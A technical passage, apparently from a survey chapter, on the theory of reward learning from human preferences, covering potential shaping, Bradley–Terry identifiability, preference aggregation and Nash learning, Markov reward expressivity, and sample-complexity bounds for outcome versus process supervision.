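Potential shaping turns version 1 into version 2. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In this case Φ is 1 just after the robot fills the kettle, 2 once the water has boiled, and 0 in all other states, including the one in which the robot has left the water cold. The intermediate values of Φ cancel in the return, as they did in the token-level derivation of DPO. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward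 Learning* that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories leave only two things about the reward function undetermined, namely potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every starting state, and the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. When judges compare only responses to the same prompt, Φ can also differ from prompt to prompt, which gives the constant described above.

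Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, with or without a KL penalty, because it lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s).

DPO's token scores are an example of potential shaping, with the value function V* as Φ. In the earlier example, "Yes" scored 0.496 although its true reward was zero. Since V* depends on the reference policy, a high score does not show that judges liked the token.

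Comparing fragments of trajectories can remove the ambiguity. If judges compared filling the kettle with doing nothing, version 1 would predict an even split and version 2 would predict 73% in favour of filling it. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. Their result assumes that judges count only the rewards inside a fragment, but someone who sees a full kettle may also consider the tea that will follow. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that a model based on regret, meaning how far actions fall short of the best ones available, identifies rewards better.

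### Reusing the reward in another environment

Developers may fit a reward in a simulator and then use it on a real robot. Potential shaping is harmless if only the transition probabilities change. For example, if the robot moves to a kitchen where pouring hot water spills half the time, boiling and pouring has a value of 1.5 under both versions of the reward and still ranks above cold tea.

New transitions cause more trouble. Suppose the robot can now stop at any point, and the developer sets the reward for stopping to zero. Under version 1, stopping after boiling the water earns nothing, so the robot pours, for an expected reward of 1.5. Under version 2, it has already collected 2 by the time the water boils, so it stops instead of pouring. The two versions would agree again if stopping at that point carried a reward of −2 in version 2, but the developer could not have learned this from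 any comparison in the first kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that nothing guarantees good behaviour when the agent can reach very different states in the new environment, because the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases. They also prove that rewards inferred from an expert's choice of actions can be arbitrarily wrong wherever the transition probabilities change, because such data reveal only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes. Trajectory comparisons avoid this problem because judges see each outcome, such as a spill or a full cup, separately. For language models, the corresponding limit is the range of responses in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that both the Bradley–Terry model and DPO identify reward differences only where comparisons cover them.

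### Where the scale comes from

We can infer from the tea comparisons that the reward for hot tea is 2 higher than for cold tea, and that the reward for cold tea is 1 higher than for a spill, only because judges sometimes choose the worse option. If judges always chose the better option, their choices would reveal only the order, and rewards of 3, 2 and 0 would fit as well as rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Noisy judgments therefore provide more information about the rewards than perfect ones, provided that the noise has the assumed form.

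The order of the trajectories is enough to pick the best one when the robot controls the outcome, but not when chance intervenes. In the kitchen with frequent spills, boiling and pouring is worth 1.5 on average, which beats cold tea if cold tea is worth 1 and loses if it is worth 2. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if judgements contain no noise, or if the function that turns reward differences into probabilities is unknown, even when there are only two candidates for that function.

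Scale also matters for language models, because the KL-penalised objective weighs reward against divergence. If one group of judges has the same preferences as another but half the noise, the fitted rewards are twice as large, which has the same effect as halving β. In the earlier example with three responses, halving β raised the probability of the best response from 0.53 to 0.80. Switching to more careful judges can therefore change the policy even if they have the same preferences as the previous ones.

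*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that give each response both a mean reward and a standard deviation, so that they can represent disagreement among judges. Because these models have to learn the noise as well as the mean, comparisons no longer determine the scale of the rewards. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 imply that the better response wins 76% of the time, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

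The solution adds two absolute labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. The only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The method therefore needs coarse absolute judgements, which comparisons were meant to replace. It improved results on four datasets with divided judgements, but the labels in those tests came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. The theorem assumes that the labels and the comparisons reflect the same underlying quality, which may not be true of labels from another model.

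### Pooling people who disagree

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward. An even split between two responses may mean that nobody has a strong preference or that two groups have strong but opposite preferences. The Bradley–Terry model represents both cases as a reward difference of zero.

Pooling different people's comparisons can reverse the order given by average rewards. Suppose a third of people prefer response X to response Y by 6 units, and the rest prefer Y by 2. On average, X leads by 0.67. But the logistic function flattens out, so making a strong preference stronger barely changes how often a response wins. X wins only 41% of comparisons, and the fitted reward puts Y ahead by 0.36. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a related result by Shirali and colleagues (2025), in which the effect of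 pooling depends on how widely preferences vary.

With more than two options, the fitted reward can also contradict the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each option's wins against all the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people ranking three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red has seven wins, blue six and green two, so red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted model predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, while the true figure is 40%.

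Red ranks first because of its wins over green. If the data contained only comparisons of red with blue, blue would rank first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove more generally in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses the developer sampled for comparison.

In other cases the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three people rank a short, a detailed and a witty reply as follows.

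| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Detailed | Witty |
| 2 | Detailed | Witty | Short |
| 3 | Witty | Short | Detailed |

Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer short to detailed, two prefer detailed to witty, and two prefer witty to short. A two-thirds majority corresponds to a reward lead of log 2, or 0.69. No set of rewards can match all three majorities, because the short reply would have to lead the detailed one, the detailed one the witty one, and the witty one the short one, each by 0.69. The best fit gives all three replies the same reward, so two-stage RLHF and DPO both return the reference policy.

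A more capable reward model does not solve this problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable prediction error into two parts. One part comes from failing to distinguish responses and shrinks as the model's internal representation gets richer. The other comes from preferences that no single reward can fit, and it grows because a richer representation exposes more conflicts. In the example, the avoidable loss is 0.057 per comparison, and all of it comes from the poor representation if the model cannot tell the short reply from the witty one, or from the cycle if it can. Dong and Poupart show that the same trade-off applies to DPO, and that training the representation and the reward together does not guarantee the best balance.

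### The von Neumann winner and Nash learning

If no reward fits the preferences, there is no best policy in the usual sense. One alternative is the von Neumann winner, a policy, possibly randomised, that wins at least half the time against any other policy:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\,\tau'\sim\pi'}\big[P(\tau\succ\tau')\big]$$

Voting theorists have studied it since the 1960s as the "maximal lottery". In the cycle above, it chooses each reply a third of the time. Against a policy that always gives the short reply, the maximal lottery wins 1/2 of the time when it also gives the short reply, 1/3 when it gives the detailed one and 2/3 when it gives the witty one, which averages 1/2. In the colour example, it always chooses blue, which beats each of the other colours with 60% of the vote. Wang and colleagues note that a maximal lottery always exists, and that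 it is the optimal policy when a reward explains the preferences and the transitions are deterministic.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, is a method for finding this policy with language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Two policies then play a game in which each is scored on how likely its response is to be preferred, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalised game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither can improve its score by changing alone.

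Their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches the equilibrium by training the current policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. They proved that, for policies that can represent any distribution, the KL divergence from the equilibrium falls at least in proportion to one over the number of steps. The latest policy itself converges, whereas in many older methods only the average of the policies does, which would require storing many copies of the model. The practical version is still reinforcement learning, in which the policy and its opponent each write a response and the reward is the predicted probability that the policy's response wins.

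Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time, compared with 48.9% for pure self-play and 14.8% for training against a fixed opponent. They say the experiment was not meant to show that either their method or RLHF is better, since the two relied on different learned models and they did little tuning. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later found a possible instability in simple self-play and proved convergence for a stabilised version under more realistic assumptions about the policy.

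Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided population better. Suppose the three rankings in the table belong to 34%, 33% and 33% of people. The short reply then has a slightly higher Borda count than the others, so a policy that only maximises reward always gives the short reply, even though 66% of people prefer the witty one to it. The von Neumann winner gives the short, detailed and witty replies 34%, 32% and 34% of the time. The difference is much smaller with a KL penalty, because the fitted rewards are almost equal. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the replies equal probability, two-stage RLHF gives them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

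*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives stronger evidence for Nash learning. It measures distortion, the worst-case ratio of average satisfaction under the best policy to average satisfaction under the learned policy. Nash learning has the lowest distortion possible from comparisons. RLHF has higher distortion without a KL constraint and exponentially higher distortion with one, and its distortion has no upper limit if the comparison pairs are not drawn independently from one distribution. These worst-case results do not show how much satisfaction is lost in ordinary use.

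People who prefer a single reward can defend the Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that it has strong guarantees, including that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response will rank higher. The count also includes wins against every alternative, which some people would consider fairer than following a narrow majority between two options.

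The Borda count's conflict with the majority can disappear when each pair has only one verdict, as in many datasets, because a response that wins all its comparisons then has the most wins and ranks first. This is less reassuring when each verdict comes from one randomly chosen person, who may not share the majority's view.

Another objection is that randomising serves people with different tastes poorly. In the cycle, it gives each person their favourite reply only a third of the time, while a model tailored to each user's taste could always provide it. Separate rewards for different groups or users would allow this and keep the rest of the RLHF procedure. Ranking responses with a single reward also takes less computation than comparing every pair, since 100 responses need only 100 scores instead of 4,950 pairwise predictions.

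### Qualities that no sum of step rewards expresses

Despite these losses, comparisons have the advantage that the developer doesn't have to write a reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes Littman and colleagues on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. It is much easier to watch two robots clean a kitchen and say which did better.

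Judgements of whole trajectories can also express preferences that step rewards cannot. Suppose a program chooses first between "colour" and "color" and then between "centre" and "center", and judges want both words to follow the same convention. Let the reward at each step depend only on which word the program is writing and which spelling it chooses, with $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the British spellings and $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the American ones. The returns of the two consistent texts add up to the same total as those of the two inconsistent texts:

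$$(b_1+b_2)+(a_1+a_2)=(b_1+a_2)+(a_1+b_2)$$

The two consistent texts therefore cannot both score higher than the two inconsistent ones. Abel and colleagues use a problem with this structure to prove that some orderings of trajectories have no matching reward function when rewards depend only on the current state and action. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid should pick any direction and keep moving that way, but the state records only its position.

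Such cases are not rare among random tasks. Abel and colleagues randomly generated sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward function. The proportion of sets with a matching reward function fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people care about, but *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines more natural tasks, including ones that have several objectives or call for avoiding risk.

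Comparisons help only if the reward model can represent the differences the judges see. A model that scores the whole text can give the consistent versions a score of 1 and the others 0. If the developer instead assumes that the return is a sum of separate step rewards, as is common in control tasks, the best fit to these judgements gives all four texts the same return.

The theorem also depends on what counts as the state. In the token-level view of a language model, the state includes all the text so far, so the reward for the second word can depend on the spelling of the first. Any score for a complete response can therefore be written as a reward on its last token. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover rewards based on the full history, but warn that these are hard to learn because the number of possible histories grows quickly. A text with 20 two-way choices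 has more than a million possible versions, and each comparison covers only two of them.

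## Theorems on the cost of one judgement per trajectory

When a judge assesses only the whole trajectory, the learner has to work out which steps deserve the credit, which should take more data than learning from a reward at every step. Several theorems quantify how much more. They give the number of trajectories needed in terms of H, the number of steps, and ε, the amount by which the learned policy's expected return may fall short of the best policy's.

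The formulas depend on how rewards are scaled. Some papers let each step's reward range from 0 to 1, so the return can reach H, while others keep the whole return between 0 and 1. If H is 20, a shortfall of 1 is 5% of the maximum return under the first convention and all of it under the second, and a bound of H⁴/ε² under the first is equivalent to H²/ε² under the second. The formulas also omit constant and logarithmic factors, so they show how fast the number of trajectories grows but not its exact value.

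### From comparisons to scores

Wang and colleagues place an interface between the judges and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the judgements so far. When the algorithm submits a trajectory, the interface checks whether these functions roughly agree on the difference between its return and that of a fixed reference trajectory. If they agree, the interface gives the algorithm that difference without consulting the judges. If they disagree, judges compare the two trajectories many times, and the interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference and discards the functions that no longer fit.

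With this interface, the algorithm needs no more trajectories than it would with true rewards, and the number of comparisons depends mainly on how complicated the reward is. One simpler scheme asks judges about every trajectory, so their workload grows with the length of training. Another fits a complete reward function in advance, which requires data from everywhere the policy might later go. Wang and colleagues argue that collecting this data is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself.

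The interface requires many comparisons when returns can differ widely. The number of comparisons grows with 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences. Wang and colleagues let each step's reward range from 0 to 1, so the returns of two 20-step trajectories can differ by 20. The slope there is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which makes 1/α² about 2 × 10¹⁷. If judges were so much noisier that a lead of 20 had the effect that a lead of 1 has in the standard model, 1/α² would be only about 10,000.

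The interface turns comparisons into scores, but the algorithm still gets only one score per trajectory and must be able to learn from it.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies a learner that sees every state and action in a trajectory but only the sum of the rewards, where each step's reward is between 0 and 1. Each trajectory gives a linear equation in the unknown step rewards, and least squares finds the rewards that best fit all the equations. For example, if two trajectories differ in a single step, the difference between their totals estimates the difference between the rewards of those two steps.

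The estimate is noisy because the total includes the randomness of all the other steps. A reward between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, while the sum of 20 independent rewards of this kind can have a standard deviation of 2.2.

For a problem with S states, A actions and known transition probabilities, Efroni and colleagues prove that the average shortfall of their algorithm drops below ε after roughly (SAH/ε)² episodes. That algorithm must solve an intractable optimisation problem in every episode, so they also give practical versions with somewhat weaker guarantees, including one that learns the transitions as it goes. REINFORCE also uses only the total, but they warn that the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with H when good actions are hard to discover.

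These bounds grow with the number of states, so they are too large to be useful for large problems. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier work on trajectory feedback, including a 2021 paper by Chatterji and colleagues, mostly relied on well-structured rewards, such as linear ones.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) allows any finite set of candidate reward functions that contains the true one. It calls one label per trajectory "outcome supervision" and one label per step "process supervision". The learner has a fixed dataset of trajectories, each with its total reward, between 0 and 1. The learner splits the data in half and uses the first half to find the step-reward function whose sums best match the totals. It then uses that function to fill in the step rewards in the second half and passes the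 result to any algorithm that expects a reward at every step.

The learned policy may produce trajectories that the dataset does not contain. Researchers measure this problem with coverage, the largest ratio of how often the target policy does something to how often the data include it. Trajectory-level coverage compares the probabilities of complete trajectories, while step-level coverage compares the probabilities of visiting a given state and taking a given action there.

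Trajectory-level coverage can be far larger than step-level coverage. Suppose a corridor has 20 steps with two actions at each, the data come from a policy that chooses uniformly at random, and the target policy takes one fixed action at each step. The target policy takes each of its actions twice as often as the random policy does, so step-level coverage is 2. But the random policy produces the target's trajectory on average only once in 2²⁰ attempts, so trajectory-level coverage is 2²⁰, or about a million. Step-level coverage cannot exceed trajectory-level coverage, because the probability of visiting a step is a sum over the trajectories that pass through it, and a ratio of sums cannot exceed the largest of the individual ratios.

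Jia and colleagues prove that step-level coverage is enough even when each label gives only a trajectory's total reward. This is surprising because a fitted reward could be too high on one step and too low on the next and still match every total in the data. Such errors are limited because different trajectories pass through the same states. For example, routes A and B may both lead to a state from which routes C and D both continue.

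| Trajectory | Total reward |
|---|---|
| A, then C | 0.5 |
| A, then D | 0.7 |
| B, then C | 0.6 |
| B, then D | not in the data |

Replacing C with D adds 0.2 and replacing A with B adds 0.1, so the missing total must be 0.8. Any fitted reward that matches the first three totals also gives the correct fourth total, however it divides the rewards among the steps. The proof extends this reasoning to noisy data and to every state that appears often enough in the data.

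Filling in the rewards adds less than ε of error once the dataset has about H³C/ε² trajectories, where C is step-level coverage. In the basic method, the data must cover every policy the algorithm might choose. A second method requires coverage of only the best policy, because it evaluates each policy under the least favourable model that still fits the data.

The same argument works for comparisons, whether the trainer fits a reward model or uses DPO, but the error bound contains an extra factor of e²ᵛ, where V is the range of possible returns. If V is 1, the trainer needs about 55 times as much data to guarantee the same error. Jia and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model, which makes large reward differences hard to measure.

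They conclude that if process supervision works better in practice, the reason is probably the algorithms and not a lack of information. Their theorem supports this only up to powers of H, and H³ is 8,000 for 20 steps.

### How much a total costs

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine the power of H more precisely. Their step rewards range from 0 to 1, so returns range from 0 to H. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits step rewards and a value function together. In each round it searches for a reward and value function that fit the data well but give the current policy a low estimated value, then shifts the policy towards the actions whose estimated value is still high. This pessimism keeps the policy from exploiting reward estimates that the data barely support.

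OPAC needs about H⁴C/ε² trajectories, where C is step-level coverage of the best policy. Ren and Xie also prove that, for some problems with C = 2, no algorithm can succeed with fewer than order H⁴/ε² trajectories. For data with step rewards, they cite a lower bound of H³/ε² from earlier work. With H = 20 and ε = 1, these two expressions equal 160,000 and 8,000. The next table gives the results for fixed datasets in common units, leaving out coverage.

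| Labels | Published bound | Range of returns | Same bound for returns from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step rewards, lower bound cited by Ren and Xie | H³/ε² | 0 to H | H/ε² |
| Totals, Ren and Xie | H⁴/ε² | 0 to H | H²/ε² |
| Totals, Jia and colleagues | H³/ε² | 0 to 1 | H³/ε² |

The newer result therefore improves on the older one by a factor of H, although the published powers suggest the opposite. The comparison is slightly uneven because Jia and colleagues allow the whole reward to come from a single step, while Ren and Xie limit the reward at each step to 1/H of the maximum total.

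Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H to compressing 20 rewards into one label. Their hard problem has the same structure as the corridor above, so the learner has no transitions to discover. At each step, one action has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2. The label is always either 0 or H, with probabilities that make its average equal to the true return, so it is far noisier than a sum of the step rewards.

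A rough calculation separates the effect of this noise from the effect of compression. Suppose Δ is 0.22, so that the best policy earns 12.2 and random choices earn 10. A simple learner compares the average label for the two actions at each step and picks the higher one. To come within 1 of the best policy, it can be wrong at no more than four or five of the 20 steps.

| Label | Standard deviation | Data needed |
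|---|---|---|
| A reward of 0 or 1 at every step | 0.5 | About 12 trajectories |
| The sum of those 20 rewards | 2.2 | About 230 trajectories |
| Either 0 or 20 for the whole trajectory | 10 | About 4,600 trajectories |
| A Bradley–Terry comparison of two trajectories | – | About 110 pairs |

For the hardest value of Δ, the first three counts grow as H², H³ and H⁴. On this problem, adding up the rewards therefore introduces one factor of H, and the coarse label introduces another. If the totals were exact, a few dozen trajectories would normally be enough, because the learner would only need to solve a system of linear equations. So the H⁴ bound is most relevant to coarse labels, such as pass or fail, and overstates the number of trajectories needed with a careful overall score.

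The upper and lower bounds also match less closely than they appear to, because the upper bound leaves out the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. In the corridor, which has 2ᴴ possible reward functions, this logarithm grows in proportion to H.

For comparisons, OPAC uses the Bradley–Terry loss instead of squared error. Ren and Xie show that the leading dependence on H and coverage stays the same, up to constants that they treat as fixed properties of the judges. But those constants also depend on H, because they involve the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible difference in return. With 20 steps and the standard Bradley–Terry model, the constants multiply the required data by about a billion. Even at the most favourable noise level, the factor is about 1,800.

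This factor comes from a worst-case guarantee and can be pessimistic, as the corridor shows. Two random trajectories in the corridor usually differ by less than 1 in return. The logistic curve is steep in that range, so each judgement is informative and about 110 pairs are enough. Comparisons are most useful between trajectories of similar quality.

### When every step must succeed

All these results assume the return is the sum of the step rewards. But a proof may be worthless if a single step is wrong. Ren and Xie represent this case by giving each step a reward of 0 or 1 and multiplying the rewards, so the return is 1 only if every step succeeds.

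They prove that the number of trajectories needed can then grow as 2ᴴ, even if transitions are deterministic and step-level coverage is 2. For H = 20, any learner needs at least 262,144 trajectories to guarantee an expected shortfall below 1/8. A lock with 20 switches that must all be in the right position has the same structure. A random setting opens it about once in a million attempts, and a setting with 19 correct switches fails in the same way as one with none. If a label showed which switches were right, one attempt would reveal the combination.

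Pass-or-fail training can still work for language models because they do not start from random choices. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right 80% of the time succeeds at the whole task 1.2% of the time, and at 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time. Training needs exponentially many trajectories when the starting policy is so weak that the data contain almost no successes.

Ren and Xie also describe products and other nonlinear combinations for which the cost stays polynomial. This requires, roughly, that two different sets of step rewards produce noticeably different outcomes on the trajectories in the data. The random settings of the lock violate this condition, since almost all of them produce the same failure.

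### Learning from totals while exploring

A learner that can try new actions also has to decide which data to collect. Chen and colleagues assume total reward is between 0 and 1 and prove that about C′H³/ε² episodes are enough when the learner receives only the total reward for each episode. Here C′ is coverability, the step-level coverage that the best possible dataset could achieve for all candidate policies at once. Comparisons give the same rate, up to a constant that depends on the judges' noise.

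Their algorithm is optimistic. It looks for a reward function and a value function that fit the data and predict a high return, then tries the corresponding policy. If the prediction is wrong, the new data reveal the error. The two functions have to be chosen together. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that first fits the reward and then plans its exploration keeps visiting uninformative states and may never find a good policy.

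They also prove that learning from totals can take exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, even when trajectories are short. Their example has two steps and known transitions, but the reward depends on d unknown numbers. About d²/ε² episodes are enough with step rewards, whereas any algorithm that learns from totals needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d.

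The proof shows that learning from the totals is as hard as a known problem in which an action gets zero reward unless it points close enough to a hidden direction. In many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the hidden one, so nearly every attempt returns an uninformative zero. This result is consistent with the upper bound because coverability is exponentially large in such a problem.

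### Advantages as step rewards

A trainer who can restart a task from the middle can use outcome checks to produce step rewards. The trainer takes an unfinished trajectory, has a policy μ complete it many times, and averages the results. For a maths problem, this average estimates the chance that μ reaches the right answer from that point.

There are two natural ways to turn such averages into step rewards. One uses the Q-value $Q^\mu(s,a)$, the expected return if μ takes over after action a. The other uses the advantage

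$$A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-V^\mu(s)$$

where $V^\mu(s)$ is the expected return from s if μ also chooses the current action. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy μ are valid step rewards, whereas Q-values can favour the wrong policy.

Their counterexample has two steps. The first step leads to state b or state c and gives no reward. In b, the good action gives a reward of 1 and the bad action gives 0. In c, the good action gives 2/3 and the bad action gives 1/2. The policy μ goes to b and would take the bad action in both states.

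| Route | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| b, bad action | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| c, good action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| c, bad action | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy trained on the Q-values goes to c and gets 2/3 instead of 1. The Q-value of the first step already includes the reward that μ would collect at the second step, so the sum counts future reward twice. Advantages avoid this by subtracting the value of the current state. This is potential shaping with $V^\mu$ as the potential, so the expected sum equals the policy's true return minus the return of μ, which is zero in this example.

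The theorem covers exact advantages. With estimated advantages, the guarantee weakens in proportion to H and to the size of the errors. Some choices of μ are much more useful than others. In the lock with 20 switches, suppose μ sets the switches at random. Setting the first switch correctly raises the chance of success from about one in a million to about two in a million, so estimating its advantage would take millions of attempts. The step rewards would be correct in principle but no easier to obtain than a successful trajectory. This method also suits automatic checks better than human judges, because every completion has to be judged separately.

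### Why text is different

The results on step-level coverage rely on different trajectories passing through the same state. This never happens in the token-level view of a language model, because the state is all the text so far. Two responses that differ in their first word stay in different states to the end, even if every later word is the same.

For text, step-level coverage is therefore no better than trajectory-level coverage. The last state and the last token together contain the complete response, so the probability of visiting the final step is the probability of the whole trajectory. Step-level coverage is the largest ratio over all steps, including the last, so it is at least as large as trajectory-level coverage. It can never be larger, so the two are equal. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that their improved guarantee for DPO is more useful in areas such as robotics.

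The loss can be large. If the corridor's state recorded all earlier actions, its step-level coverage would rise from 2 to about a million. The example with routes A, B, C and D would also fail, because D after A and D after B would be separate steps with unrelated rewards. For a language model, if the target policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability 10% higher than the reference policy does, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the whole response is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

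However, coverage need not grow with length if a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. The best policy, given by the closed-form solution, can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(V/β), where V is the range of possible scores. When V is 1, this limit is about 22,000 if β is 0.1 and about 2.7 if β is 1, regardless of the response's length. Jia and colleagues assume a bound of this kind for every policy that DPO considers. Under such a bound, coverage depends mainly on how hard the trainer optimises.

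Real reward models also do not treat every prefix as unrelated to every other. A network that has learned to recognise an arithmetic error in one response can often recognise it in another. Ren and Xie mention that theorists can replace the coverage ratio with weaker conditions that account for what the candidate functions can distinguish. The bounds for text are therefore weak guarantees and do not prove that training from whole-response judgements must fail.

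Another remedy is to restore a state that different trajectories can share. Suppose a model fills in the last 20 cells of a sudoku puzzle. It could enter the correct digits in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a state that records the full history treats each order separately. If the state records only the current grid, all of these orders pass through the same set of about a million (2²⁰) partially completed grids. What the model learns about a grid then applies regardless of the order in which the grid was filled, and step-level coverage can again be much better than trajectory-level coverage.

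This works if the shorter state contains everything that affects later steps and the final judgement. The current grid is enough for sudoku, and a list of the remaining goals may be enough for a formal proof. Ordinary prose has no obvious equivalent, since judges may care about tone, repetition or consistent spelling, which all depend on the earlier wording.

### How many bits a judgement carries

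Information theory gives a limit that holds for any algorithm and any definition of the state. A label with two possible values carries at most one bit. If a response passes a check with probability p, the average information in the result is at most

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Bits per attempt, at most |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

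At a success rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits of information, but a failure carries only about 0.014. The average is 0.08 bits per response, regardless of the response's length. It is the same at a success rate of 99%, because the results are equally predictable.

Comparisons have the same limit of one bit, and disagreement among judges lowers it. If a judge picks the better of two responses 73% of the time, the verdict carries at most 0.16 bits about which one is better. Rankings carry more per prompt, but less than one bit per pair. The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses carry at most 18.5 bits in total, because only 362,880 rankings are possible.

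In the lock example, the limit is close to the number of attempts the learner actually needs. Identifying one of 2²⁰ combinations takes 20 bits. A random attempt succeeds about once in a million tries and provides about 0.00002 bits, so the learner needs roughly a million attempts. For the corridor with labels of 0 or 20, the one-bit limit is far too optimistic. It implies that 20 trajectories could be enough to identify the best action at all 20 steps, but each label provides only about 0.002 bits about the actions because it depends so weakly on them.

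How much information training must supply depends on what the model already knows. If pretraining has left a thousand equally plausible strategies, choosing among them takes about 10 bits. Getting those bits takes at least 10 attempts if half of them succeed, and at least 120 if 1% do. A trainer can therefore get more information from each attempt by choosing problems that the current model solves about half the time.

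## Theorems on rewards that depend on few features

Because a comparison carries at most one bit of information, the number of comparisons a trainer needs depends on how much there is to learn about the reward. Suppose a network describes each response with 4,096 numerical features, the number that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives for LLaMA 7B, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If every feature may matter, the trainer has 4,096 weights to estimate. If only 10 matter, finding out which ones takes about 98 bits, and then only 10 weights remain to be estimated. In theory, a reward model can learn such a sparse reward from fewer comparisons. DPO may be unable to, because the best policy for a sparse reward is usually not sparse itself.

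### Learning a sparse reward

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that the features are fixed, that at most k of the d weights are nonzero, and that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one. They measure error by taking the difference in reward within each pair in the data and averaging the squared gap between its true and fitted values over all n pairs. For example, a pair with a true difference of 1 and a fitted difference of 1.3 contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the average.

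When all d features may matter, the lowest error that any method can guarantee in the hardest case falls as d/n. Yao and colleagues prove that sparsity lowers this to

$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}$$

The total number of features now appears only inside a logarithm, so adding thousands of irrelevant ones costs little.

The ℓ0-constrained estimator achieves this rate. It tries every set of k features and keeps the set that makes the judgements most probable, which is impractical because there are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 features from 4,096. The ℓ1-regularised estimator is a practical substitute that adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty per unit of weight is the same however small the weight is, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the original loss faster than it increases the penalty. Yao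 and colleagues prove that this estimator's error falls at least as fast as √(k log d/n), and at least as fast as k log d/n if the features are not too strongly correlated.

### Why the best policy is not sparse

Suppose a reply consists of an opening and an ending, and judges care only whether the ending cites a source. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 if not, and β is 1. A reward model needs only one feature to represent this reward. A policy also has to choose the opening, and some openings are followed by a cited source more often than others.

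| Opening | Chance that the reference policy then cites a source | Value of the opening |
|---|---|---|
| "According to" | 90% | 0.935 |
| "Researchers say" | 50% | 0.620 |
| "Probably" | 10% | 0.159 |

No opening receives any reward, yet the best policy raises the odds of "According to" over "Probably" by a factor of 2.2. The reward depends on only one relevant feature, but the policy needs many to get such factors right for every opening, because it has to capture whatever affects how the reference policy continues. These features may include the opening's topic, grammar and tone.

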